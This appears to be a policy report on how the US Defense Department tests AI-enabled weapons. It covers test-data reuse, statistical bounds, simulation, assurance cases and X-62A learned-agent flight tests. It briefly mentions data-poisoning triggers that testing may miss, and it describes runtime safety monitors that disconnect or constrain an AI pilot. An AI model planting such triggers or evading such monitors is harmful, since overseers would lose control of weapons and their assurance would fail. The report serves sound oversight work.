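Sometimes testers cannot query the model separately and can only operate the whole drone. For these cases, the Department of Defense guidebook recommends tests aimed at common weaknesses of machine learning, such as sensitivity to small changes and poor worst-case performance. For example, testers might fly the drone past the same parked truck 20 times at slightly different angles. If it fails to detect the truck on one pass, they have found a fault but may not know which part of the system caused it.

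If the contractor does not share its training data, testers cannot check whether those data already include their test images. The simplest solution is to take new photographs after the contractor has delivered the model, preferably somewhere the contractor has never worked.

Test data is harder to keep secret when the model runs on the vendor's own servers. Testers have to send their images to the vendor to get an answer, so the images are no longer secret after the first test. A contract can forbid the vendor to keep them, but the government would have difficulty verifying that the vendor complied. It is safer to run a copy of the model on government computers or, if that isn't possible, to use each image only once.

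### How withheld data wear out

The contractor gets some information from the scores alone, even if it never sees a withheld image. Suppose the contractor retrains the drone's detector 20 times and every version has a true recall of exactly 80%. Testers score each version on the same 400 targets and tell the contractor the results.

The scores will differ by chance. Their standard error, which measures the typical size of these chance differences, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. About two thirds of the versions will score between 78% and 82%. But the highest of 20 independent scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

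80% + 1.87 × 2 points ≈ 83.7%

If the contractor delivers the version with the highest score, it will look nearly 4 points better than it is, even if nobody cheats. If the Army requires a score of 83%, a single version has about a 7% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 versions will pass is nearly 80%.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the 20 scores as independent. Versions of the same detector tend to miss the same trucks, so their scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the best score would average about 82.6%. But a real contractor would keep the changes that raised the score, including some that helped only with these 400 targets, and the error could grow with each round.

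A contractor that retrains its detector every month would produce 20 versions in less than two years. The Department of Defense manual has no rule about how often testers may reuse withheld data.

### How to make the data last

The most reliable remedy is to test on new data. If testers score the winning version on 400 new targets, its expected recall falls back to 80%. Collecting and labelling new images is expensive, but every operational test flight produces more of them. Testers would have to control the drone's recordings, because a company technician repairing the drone could otherwise copy them.

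Cutting the number of tests by three quarters removes only about a third of the error, because the best of five versions would still average about 82.3%. Telling the contractor only whether each version passed does not solve the problem either, because a version can still pass by chance.

A better rule would make the contractor use the shared test set to choose one version before the testers open the withheld set. The contractor could then not pick the luckiest of 20 scores on the withheld set. If the chosen version failed and the contractor submitted another, the withheld set would again start to become less reliable as a test, but much more slowly.

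The manual encourages testers to enlarge the independent set over time and to describe the planned growth in advance. With 1,600 targets instead of 400, the standard error would be 1 point, and the best of 20 versions would average about 81.9%. Adding new images does not undo the effect of reusing the old ones, so testers should report results for the two groups separately. If a detector scores 84% on old images and 80% on new ones, the higher score may be due to reuse. With 400 targets in each group, the standard error of that difference is 2.8 points, so a 4-point gap suggests an effect from reuse but does not prove it.

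Enlarging the test set also makes scores harder to compare. If testers add 300 targets in snow, a new version of the model may score lower than last year's even if it is better. They can compare the two fairly by running last year's version on the enlarged set too.

### Should testers share the images a model gets wrong?

An engineer who is told only that a detector's recall on trucks was 71% can do little to improve it. Seeing the photographs of the trucks it missed would help much more, but the engineer could then train the detector on them, and its next score on the same test would partly reflect how well it had memorized those photographs.

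Testers can often avoid this choice by describing the fault to the contractor. If they report that the detector misses trucks under nets beyond two kilometres, the contractor can take its own photographs of trucks under nets. The detector may then handle nets better in general, which is what the Army wants, and testers can still use the withheld images. When a description is not enough, testers can release some of the images the detector failed on, move them to the shared test set and replace them with new withheld images.

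Withholding test data is harder to justify when the target is rare. If the Army has only 60 photographs of a new enemy missile launcher, reserving 30 for testing halves the contractor's training data. Those 30 would also give an imprecise estimate of the model's recall, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points if recall is 80%. It probably makes sense to share most of the photographs and rely more on field tests against a realistic mock-up.

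According to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, the department may have sensitive mission data that would help train a model but that it cannot share with the contractor for security reasons. These data are well suited to an independent test because the contractor has never seen them. But testers may then spend time confirming a weakness that the contractor could have fixed with access to the data.

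No weapon programme appears to have published who its trusted agent is, what access its contract secured or how often it has reused its withheld data. A reader of a test report therefore cannot tell whether a good score came from the first version of the model scored on that data or the twentieth. Testers could easily fix this by reporting how many earlier versions they had scored on the same data.

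## How much testing is enough?

The Department of Defense sets no standard number of tests. The 48 flights in the sample plan for the Army drone could be too few for an armed drone and far too many for a program that sorts old photographs. The department's manuals tell testers to match the amount of testing to the risk and justify their choice, so the people who write the test strategy do most of the calculation.

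### Matching the test to the risk

The idea of matching testing to risk is older than the AI guidance. *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems* (2010), from the operational test director's office (DOT&E), told the lead test agency to record the risk of each capability in a new computer system and its possible effect on the mission. The agency then used this analysis to set the level of operational testing.

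The 2024 rules require two assessments. One of these, the risk-based level of test assessment, determines how much independent testing a programme needs before each decision and how much data testers can use from earlier tests. The Department of Defense manual on test strategies gives nine example factors for this assessment, including the system's complexity, the harm a failure could do, the quality of the requirements, and how closely the test environment resembles real operations. It gives no weights or formula, so two teams could reach different answers from the same facts.

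Independent testers can also do less if the contractor tested well. This makes sense for a gearbox, but it is riskier for a learned component, because the contractor's test images often come from the same collection as its training images. If that collection has few images of snow, the contractor could test on thousands of images and still learn little about how the component performs in snow.

The mission-based risk assessment covers what could stop a unit from carrying out its mission. It uses system-theoretic process analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with an unacceptable loss and works back through the commands and feedback that could cause it. For the drone, the loss might be an attack on an ambulance. A soldier could approve the launch because the detector mislabelled the ambulance, or because jamming delayed the video and the box on the screen marked the wrong vehicle.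 The team would plan trials for both scenarios. It must also consider combined threats, such as jamming and decoys.

If a programme is not on the oversight list, the official who decides whether it goes ahead also approves its test strategy. That official may be under pressure to keep the programme on schedule.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers show the detector 300 ambulances and it never labels one as a tank. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

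(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. With 48 flights and no failures, it is about 6%. One failure raises the number of trials needed to support the 1% bound from 300 to about 475, and a second raises it to about 630.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the situation arises. If the Army's drones encounter 2,000 ambulances during a campaign, a 1% failure rate means about 20 wrong labels.

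A rule that allows no failures can also often reject good systems. A detector that mislabels one ambulance in 200 is well within the 1% limit, but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake. With 2,000 trials, testers could allow 12 failures and still have enough evidence that the error rate is within the limit, and the same detector would pass about 79% of the time. Running 2,000 trials is practical with stored images but not with flights.

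The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials were video frames from ten passes over the same ambulance, they might provide little more evidence than ten trials, which would support a much looser bound of 26%.

The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 15 of the 300 ambulances were in snow, the bound for snow alone would be about 18%. If none were, the test would give no bound for snow. More trials in clear weather would not help with distribution shift.

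### How different are the test data?

The Department of Defense manual on AI requires test agencies to define what makes a test adequate. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how well the test data match the combinations of features found in operations.

A simple way to measure the first is to compare the mix of conditions:

| | Clear | Haze | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
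| Training images | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Test images | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expected in operations | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The shares in the training and test images differ by 30, 10 and 20 points. Half the sum of these differences is 30%, on a scale where 0% means the same mix and 100% means no overlap. The manual does not set a target for this figure. Testers also need to compare the images with the mix expected in operations, because a test set full of sandstorms would score high but be nearly useless for a winter deployment. By the same method, the test images are 25% away from the expected mix and the training images are 50% away.

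Conventional software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* describes this measure as inadequate for machine learning. For example, a single photograph can run nearly every line of an image detector's code. Researchers have tried instead to count how many of the model's internal units the test images activate. But the images can activate every unit even if none of them shows a truck under a camouflage net.

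### Covering the combinations

Suppose eight conditions, such as weather, terrain, distance and jamming, affect the drone, and each has three levels. There are 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations, so the Army cannot fly them all.

Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of levels from different conditions appear in at least one flight. The eight conditions form 28 pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, for a total of 252. Each flight covers 28 of these combinations, and about 15 well-chosen flights can cover all 252.

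A smaller example with four conditions shows how this works. There are 81 full combinations and 54 pairs of levels, and these nine flights cover every pair:

| Flight | Weather | Terrain | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Road | Day | 1 km |
| 2 | Clear | Field | Dusk | 2 km |
| 3 | Clear | Forest | Night | 3 km |
| 4 | Haze | Road | Dusk | 3 km |
| 5 | Haze | Field | Night | 1 km |
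| 6 | Haze | Forest | Day | 2 km |
| 7 | Snow | Road | Night | 2 km |
| 8 | Snow | Field | Day | 3 km |
| 9 | Snow | Forest | Dusk | 1 km |

If the detector always fails in snow at night, flight 7 will reveal it. Nine flights chosen at random could easily miss that pair. Pairwise testing can therefore use few tests to find faults that one or two conditions reliably cause, and many faults in ordinary software are like this.

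However, if the detector fails only when it is snowing, in a forest and at night all at once, none of the nine flights will show it. They cover 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings. With eight conditions there are 1,512 such combinations, and 15 flights can cover at most 840 of them.

Pairwise testing also provides very little information about failure rates. If the detector fails half the time in snow at night, flight 7 has an even chance of showing no failure. After one clean trial, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 95%. Lowering that bound to about 10% for every pair in the eight-condition example would take 30 clean trials per pair, which requires at least 270 flights (252 × 30 / 28).

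Testers also have to decide which combinations matter. Suppose 40 of the 252 pairs cannot occur in operations, and the test data include 170 of the other 212. Coverage is then 80%. That may be fine if the missing pairs are rare, but not if they include camouflage nets at the range where soldiers usually fire.

Coverage measures include only the conditions that someone has listed. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), a research report for the operational test director, describes work on a method that learns which features of the data to use when measuring coverage. This could reveal gaps that people would miss, but a commander may find it hard to act on a gap that nobody has named.

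### What simulation adds

Simulation can supply many of the missing combinations. The drone's test plan paired its 48 live flights with 2,000 virtual ones in heavy snow and with a damaged camera. But if the simulated snow is thinner than real snow, even 2,000 perfect flights would show only that the drone works in thin snow.

DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers add runs, from systematic uncertainty, which does not. Suppose the detector finds 62% of 2,000 simulated trucks in snow, but only 50% of 40 real ones. The simulated figure looks precise, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. But the live figure has a standard error of about 8 points, so the 12-point gap could come from a fault in the simulator or from chance.

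Testers can use a power analysis to work out in advance how much live data they need to tell the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap, they would need roughly 140 real trucks in snow. Simulation therefore replaces fewer live tests than the 2,000 virtual flights might suggest.

The operational test agency decides whether to accredit a simulation for operational testing, and may accredit it only for a particular use and range of conditions. Nobody may validate a simulation with the data used to build it, just as a developer should not judge a detector on its training images. For programmes on the oversight list, accreditation must come before the runs whose results count towards the evaluation, unless the director grants a waiver.

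The DoD manual also tells testers to collect live data in a way that limits extrapolation, which means using a simulation outside the conditions where they have checked it. Where they have no live data, they must describe the results as limited, and the agency may have to refuse accreditation. Testers can sometimes use physical laws to extrapolate. Optics can predict how much smaller a truck will look from four kilometres than from three, but no comparable law predicts whether the detector will still recognise it. It is therefore safer to simulate the picture and run the real detector on it than to simulate the detector as well.

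A good way to check a simulation over time is to use it to predict the result of each live test, compare the prediction with the actual result, and correct the simulation. The two Pentagon test offices also jointly produced DoD's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025).

Some of the difficulty is organisational. In their literature review, Freeman and colleagues found that the basic methods of verification and validation were fairly well understood. The harder problems included uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, the subjectivity of accreditation, and competing interests within organisations. For example, a programme that has spent millions on a simulator will be reluctant to accept that it models snow incorrectly.

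### What to repeat after an update

Regression testing checks whether a change to one part of a system has caused or exposed faults in the unchanged parts. DoD's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) calls for regression testing while developers build a release, when testers examine it, and before it goes into service.

Retraining can affect a model's behaviour everywhere, so a retrained detector has no unchanged part that testers can safely skip. Fortunately, rerunning stored images is cheap. Suppose the old detector found 800 of 1,000 trucks and the new one finds 830. The new version looks better, and overall it is. But it may have found 80 trucks that the old one missed and missed 50 that the old one found. If 35 of those 50 were under nets, testers should repeat the flights with nets, even though the contractor retrained the detector only to improve it in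 snow. (Testers should keep some images for later versions, since withheld data become less reliable with reuse.)

Flights are much more expensive to repeat. If the contractor retrained the detector every month and testers repeated all 48 flights each time, the testers would need 576 flights a year. The Department of Defense manual on AI requires test plans to relate changes in performance to earlier tests, but it does not specify how many flights to repeat.

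How much retesting a system needs should depend on what changed. A new map on the soldier's screen requires tests with soldiers, but the detector's earlier scores still apply if its inputs are the same. If the contractor compresses the detector to fit a smaller computer, testers can run the old and new versions on the same images and make a few flights to check the timing. A new camera affects nearly everything, including the simulation, and probably justifies repeating most of the test.

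Operational testers must also confirm that a unit can return to the previous software version under realistic conditions. If it can do so reliably, a fault that testers miss in an update is less dangerous, provided someone notices it in time.

### Using old results to judge a new version

The Department of Defense instruction on operational testing calls better sequential testing with Bayesian or similar methods "critical". Bayesian methods start with an estimate from earlier evidence and adjust it as new results arrive.

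Suppose the drone with the old detector succeeded in 45 of 50 missions, and the new version succeeds in 6 of its first 10. Testers can include the old missions but count each one as only a fraction, *w*, of a new mission. The combined success rate is then:

(6 + 45*w*) / (10 + 50*w*)

If *w* is 0, testers ignore the old missions and the estimate is 60%. The estimate is 75% if *w* is 0.2 and 85% if *w* is 1. If the requirement is 80%, whether the new version passes depends on the choice of *w*.

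The testers should therefore choose *w* before the new flights, based on how much the detector has changed. Some statistical methods reduce the weight when old and new results disagree, but ten flights are too few to show reliably whether they do. Reporting the result for several values of *w* would show readers how much it depends on the old results.

Freeman and colleagues developed Bayesian approaches that combine contractor, developmental, live fire and operational tests with simulation results. Combining them could make good use of scarce data, but the contractor's results could outweigh the independent ones because there are more of them. Even if each contractor image had a weight of only 0.01, 10,000 of them would count as much as 100 new trials.

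Choosing sensible weights also requires good records. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* recommends documenting the conditions and realism of each test and sharing summaries of the developer's data. In its example of a drone that tracks people and vehicles, a map of the errors showed most of them near the edges of the picture. Given such a summary, an independent tester might place more targets there, even without access to the contractor's full data.

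### Stopping early

In sequential testing, the number of trials depends on the results so far. Suppose the Army would accept a detector that finds 90% of trucks and reject one that finds 70%. The 90% detector is about 1.29 times as likely as the 70% detector to find a given truck (0.9/0.7), and a third as likely to miss it (0.1/0.3). Testers start at 1 and multiply by the matching ratio after each find or miss. They accept the detector if the product reaches 19 and reject it if the product falls to 1/19, which keeps the risk of accepting a 70% detector, or of rejecting a 90% one, at about 5%.

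Testers could accept the detector if it found the first 12 trucks, or reject it if it missed the first three. On average, the sequential test would need fewer than 25 trucks if the detector's true detection rate were 90% or 70%, compared with about 40 in a fixed-length test with similar error rates. If the true rate were around 80%, the sequential test could need as many trucks as the fixed-length test, or more.

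Testers must write the stopping rule before they start. If they stop when the score looks good, a poor detector gets many chances to pass by luck. They must also mix the conditions from the beginning, because otherwise the first 12 trucks might all be on a sunny road.

### Replacing the count with an argument

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing the final judgement instead on an assurance case, a structured argument that a programme would make for each system. The main claim is always that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Staff at the CDAO, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory wrote the paper.

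The programme would divide this claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. Part of an assurance case for the drone might look like this, with an extra column for weaknesses:

| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crews find enough enemy vehicles | 48 flights and 6,000 withheld images | Few flights involved nets |
| The detector rarely labels an ambulance as a tank | 300 clean trials | Only 15 were in snow |
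| The simulation represents snow well enough | 2,000 simulated trucks compared with 40 real ones | Nobody has explained the 12-point gap |
| The Army will notice if performance falls | Monthly searches of unmarked video | Funding may end after fielding |

The process has three phases. The programme first describes the system, defines the claims and decides what evidence each claim needs. It then tests the system, fixes problems and builds the case until the relevant people accept it. Once the system is in use, the programme monitors it and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks may have appeared.

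An assurance case could catch problems that separate specialist reviews miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both could approve the robot without considering whether a misleading pattern could make its AI steer dangerously. A single argument that the robot moves safely would make that gap easier to see. The programme could also reuse evidence from existing safety, security and legal reviews instead of repeating tests for each office.

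The framework is a proposal and would not replace existing test requirements. The paper acknowledges that programmes need more detail before they can apply it, and does not report a trial on a real system.

### Can a persuasive argument be wrong?

People who want a system to pass can choose the claims and evidence that favour it. For example, a contractor could cite 300 ambulance trials without a failure and leave out an earlier series with six failures. Each statement in the argument would be true, but the conclusion could be false. A test count is harder to manipulate if an independent party sets the number of tests and their conditions in advance.

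The proposal's protection against this is fairly weak. Developers would set the criteria that others use to express their confidence in the system. Reviewers would be "appropriate stakeholders", as the programme's own plan defines them, and the framework assigns no specific roles. It allows but does not require a reviewer with managerial independence, as the IEEE defines it.

Requiring each case to include all failed and abandoned tests would help, and so would giving the reviewer the raw data. A programme could also pay a second team to argue that the drone is unsafe. This would be expensive, but probably worthwhile for a system that helps soldiers choose targets.

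A reviewer also needs to know when to stop asking for more evidence. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately set no acceptable level of performance or risk. The 2024 manual on AI suggests that withheld datasets should cover operations "with statistical significance" but gives no confidence level. Without an agreed threshold, the amount of testing can depend on how cautious the reviewer is or how short of money the programme manager is.

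Each programme could set its own limits before testing. A single limit for the whole department would not work, because a photograph sorter and an armed drone do not need the same evidence. If the drone's test strategy required its detector to label fewer than 1% of ambulances as tanks, with 95% confidence, everyone would know that the test would need at least 300 trials with ambulances and no such errors. They could then argue about the cost before anyone knew whether the drone would pass.

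## What have the service test organisations done in practice?

Pentagon guidance leaves most decisions about test data, flights and pass marks to testers and programme offices in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Air Force asked for outside advice on AI testing before the 2024 manual existed, and the resulting study is a baseline for judging later changes.

### The Air Force in 2023

The Air Force wanted to know how well it could test AI under operational conditions, and in particular what the Air Force Test Center could do. The center tests aircraft and weapons during development and runs the Test Pilot School. A workshop summary from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists a further task of recommending research that might help detect and limit the "corruption" of AI.

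The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that the Air Force had not yet bought modern AI through the standard process for a major programme. Its AI projects were research, demonstrations, prototypes or upgrades to existing systems, such as the addition of Project Maven to an intelligence system. Each project had improvised its own tests. Most of those the committee reviewed followed sound commercial practice, but the Air Force had no standard, repeatable test process. One speaker told the committee that Air Force testers were "not classically trained" for this kind of work. The committee thought the service was no further behind than most government agencies.

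Much of the study is about the line between developmental and operational testing. The Air Force traditionally treats them as separate phases, and an aircraft that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. But a model that developers keep retraining never clearly leaves development. The committee therefore wanted designers, testers and users to work together continuously, even though this would make the testers less independent. It also recommended red-team attacks and considered independent red teams especially valuable.

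The National Academies agreed with the operational test director's office that, for AI critical to safety or a mission, testers should run an operational test before troops receive any substantial new version. The committee suggested this could be a "mini" test, perhaps partly in simulation, and expected later updates to need less testing than early ones. For monthly updates to the Army drone, a two-day test each time would take 24 days a year, compared with 36 weeks for repeating the full three-week test.

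Project Maven had already shown that some of this work could be done faster. In an early use of an independent test dataset, one company built a system that scored new models on withheld data and cut evaluation time from months to hours. But a vendor that can get a score in hours can also get 20 scores in a month, so the withheld data may stop being a reliable test sooner. The committee pointed out another limit. These tools measured a model's accuracy in isolation and mostly dealt with images.

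Commercial systems for retraining and monitoring models usually assume a fast, constant connection to a data centre. Units at the front may not have one, so the committee expected some to need the people and computers to retrain and retest models in the field. Such a unit would both develop and test its models, and the study does not resolve who would check its work.

The committee was fairly sceptical about published research on attacks, most of which assumed that the attacker had unrestricted access to the model. It thought such access unlikely for a protected Air Force system. Defences worked against known attacks but not new ones, and making a model more robust often made it less accurate. Current test methods may miss some hidden triggers planted by data poisoning.

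### What the committee recommended

The study makes 18 recommendations. The most prominent is that the Air Force appoint a "champion" for AI testing, a general or senior civilian with authority across the service. Three Air Force organisations share responsibility for testing, and the committee found that nobody below the Secretary and the service chiefs could make all of them change. In 2022 the Air Force had given the commander of the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida a second job as chief of AI test and operations. The committee welcomed the appointment but judged that it gave the commander too little authority.

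Other recommendations are that the Air Force should identify staff with AI testing skills, track them through their careers, and consider posting some to operational units. It should also collect data from aircraft in a form that developers can use to retrain AI models. The Air Force lacked standard ways to measure how well people and AI work together, and should develop them.

Some work had begun before the study appeared. The CDAO and AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, set up a proving ground at Eglin in 2022 to assess commercial technology and design test plans for it. The 96th Operations Group was preparing course material on AI testing. In 2020, Edwards Air Force Base in California published a handbook on testing autonomous aircraft but deliberately left out autonomy that uses AI.

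One of the main gaps the committee found was that the operational test director had issued no formal AI guidance for the department. The 2024 manual now provides it, and the developmental test office added its two guidebooks in 2025. The Air Force has also gone considerably further in the air than it had when the committee met.

### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Test Pilot School at Edwards flies it. The school worked with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose Air Combat Evolution programme used dogfights, or close-range air combat, to study whether pilots could trust AI. These are the main tests with the X-62A and its successors:

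| Date | Test | Who or what was flying | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 12 flights against simulated opponents | Learned agents | Some differences from simulation |
| September 2023 | Dogfights against F-16s with human pilots | Learned agents | Safety pilots never took over, and the score is secret |
| September 2024 | 14 test points for new safety software | Human pilot | Passed all 14 |
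| April 2026 | Interceptions using a live infrared sensor | AI agent | 27 completed in eight flights |
| By July 2026 | Flights in a converted fleet F-16 | AI agent | The agent controlled the jet |
| Planned | Several AI agents and aircraft together | AI agents with human supervision | None yet |

The dogfighting agents learned through reinforcement learning in a simulator, over "billions" of simulations according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They consistently beat human pilots in the simulator, but it had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Any win that relied on a turn the real jet could not survive is weak evidence of how the agents would perform in combat. The team added a rule against overloading before the live flights.

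Because these agents were trained this way, the 2024 manual's AI procedures would not have covered them even if the manual had existed at the time.

### Two hundred limits and a safety pilot

Before the first flight, nobody knew how an agent would behave in a real jet, so the team made the aircraft's safety independent of the agent. According to The Air Current, a system from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. If the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot, who can also disconnect the agent at any time.

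The upgrade that let the X-62A run learned models did not change this system. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that no test had carried more risk than ordinary F-16 flying. This use of a backup system is runtime assurance, the method that the developmental guidebooks recommend, and this backup had been in use for more than 20 years.

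It also made testing much faster. DARPA skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which had its own agents for longer-range combat, reported that engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes. They could also fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours. With a conventional flight control program, a change to critical code would normally require new safety checks before the next flight.

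The safety limits do not cover tactics. An agent that stays within all of them may still fly into an enemy's line of fire, or shoot when a friendly aircraft is in the way. The team had to train and test for tactical rules separately. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes a programme update that lists combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire among the requirements, and says the team did this before formal verification methods for such AI were available.

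### Changing the software between flights

Four organisations supplied dogfighting agents for the December 2022 flights. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. Shield AI, one of the four developers, gives an example in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots noticed that the agent closed in too aggressively when about to fire its gun. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target, and engineers built it into the training. Shield AI says precision and safety improved immediately in later tests.

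Early testing with users can reveal problems like this one. A pilot in the cockpit could see what was wrong with the agent's behaviour, even though it may well have earned a high reward in the simulator.

By the end of the dogfights, the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That is an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. (Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights before the dogfights rather than in total.)

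Such rapid change helps development but makes the results hard to combine. If the 21 flights had been independent trials of one unchanging agent, and the safety pilots never had to take over, the 95% upper bound on the rate of takeovers would be about 13% per flight. But the flights involved several agents and many versions of each. The last version may have flown only a few times, in which case its upper bound would be much higher.

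### What the dogfights showed

The September 2023 dogfights began with the agent defending itself and built up to head-on attacks. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never used the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. That is strong evidence that they found the agent's flying acceptable, but it does not show whether any of the 200 automatic limits tripped, which would be a better measure of how close the agent came to flying unsafely.

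Officials would not disclose how many dogfights the agent won, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, told reporters that the purpose was to establish a way of testing such agents safely (Defense One, 2024). The tests achieved that purpose, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the agent was good at air combat, because the public has neither the score nor the starting conditions of each fight. The officials who described the results had also helped to run the tests, so the public account is not an independent evaluation.

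DARPA also tried to measure trust without relying only on questionnaires. A pilot who says the AI is fine but tenses up whenever the jet turns probably does not trust it yet. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in training jets with sensors that recorded their physical responses while an AI handled the close combat and they managed the wider battle.

The safety pilot will be the hardest part of this method to carry over, because the uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters will have nobody on board to take control. In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The Air Force can fly test aircraft without such a route, but it would need one to operate a fleet.

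### A safety monitor that steers

Software could replace the safety pilot by correcting the aircraft before it reaches a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests of such software on the X-62A in September 2024. The software uses control barrier functions, which restrict how fast an aircraft may approach a limit.

Suppose *h* is the jet's height in feet above a minimum altitude. A simple rule would be:

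d*h*/d*t* ≥ −0.1*h*

At 5,000 feet above the minimum, the jet may descend at up to 500 feet per second. At 500 feet above it, the limit is 50 feet per second, and at the minimum the jet may not descend at all. A jet that starts above the minimum and follows this rule can never go below it, whatever the pilot or agent commands. The proof assumes that the jet can respond as the software expects, so engineers still need to test it in flight.

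The software on the X-62A blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots tried to exceed the limits. These results support a mathematical argument that analysts can check line by line, whereas 14 passes would be weak evidence for a learned component.

A human pilot flew the aircraft in these tests, so they do not show how the software would work with a learned agent. In principle it should not matter who gives the commands, but an agent might switch between extreme commands many times a second, which no human pilot would do, and the software's corrections could then make the aircraft hard to control.

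### Live sensors and ordinary F-16s

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the X-62A tests still lacked real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat. An agent that receives the enemy's exact position over a data link has a much easier job than one that has to find the enemy.

The Test Pilot School addressed the sensor problem in April 2026. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes an agent that used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. The X-62A intercepted a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights, according to figures from Lockheed Martin, the sensor's maker, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. That total counts completed interceptions, so calculating a success rate would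 also require the number of attempts.

In a parallel programme that month, the school installed an agent from an outside supplier and tested improved rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The X-62A has yet to receive a planned new radar.

Testing has also moved beyond a single research aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling a converted F-16 at Eglin. The conversion kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot can switch between human and AI control. Several F-16s have been converted, so testers should be able to run more flights and check whether an agent behaves the same way in different aircraft. The next stage is to fly several agents and aircraft at longer range.

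### Plans at the Army, Navy and Air Force

GAO visited a main test organisation in each military department for its December 2025 review. These organisations had plans for better simulation, shared networks and more skilled staff. Most of the plans would help with any complex weapon, not only AI-enabled ones. GAO did not assess how far each organisation had carried out its plans, but officials described some results.

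The Army Test and Evaluation Command has built digital models of its vehicle test ranges. It can run far more trials on them than on a real range, and can simulate weather that does not occur on the day of a test. It has also run a test that combined real and virtual equipment at sites across the country. A 2024 Army task force wanted to connect the whole command through one test network, and to collect and analyse data in the cloud.

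The Air Force's operational test agency planned a similar move to digital environments in its vision for 2030. The Navy agency's 2022 roadmap included better cyber testing, and Navy officials described a digital test plan that should take less time to write.

Money is a common obstacle. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers depend on individual programmes to pay for new tools, and that programmes with small budgets struggle to do so. Testers therefore lack financial independence in getting equipment as well as in running individual tests. Several departments also said they could not match private-sector pay for people with digital skills.

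Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers historically did not share their findings until they had signed the final report. A contractor that retrains a model every month could produce several new versions while waiting for those findings.

### GAO's 13 recommendations

GAO compared test policies with company practice, concentrating on policies because they are binding, while guidance is usually optional. It also looked at documents from eight weapon programmes. Officials from nearly half the programmes said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy, the plan that shapes what the contract will require. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. The developmental guidebook tells programmes to negotiate access early to prevent this problem.

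The recommendations cover three changes. Testers should contribute to the acquisition strategy, including on access to digital twins (detailed computer models of a system) and digital threads (linked records of its design and test data). Testing should happen in repeated rounds as the design develops. Test plans should also include agreements that commit users to giving regular feedback. The replies varied a good deal:

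| Who should act | Early advice from testers | Repeated rounds of testing | User agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two Pentagon test offices | Partly agreed | Partly agreed | Partly agreed |
| Air Force | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Army | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Navy | Partly agreed | Partly agreed | Disagreed |
| Pentagon acquisition office | Agreed | No recommendation | No recommendation |

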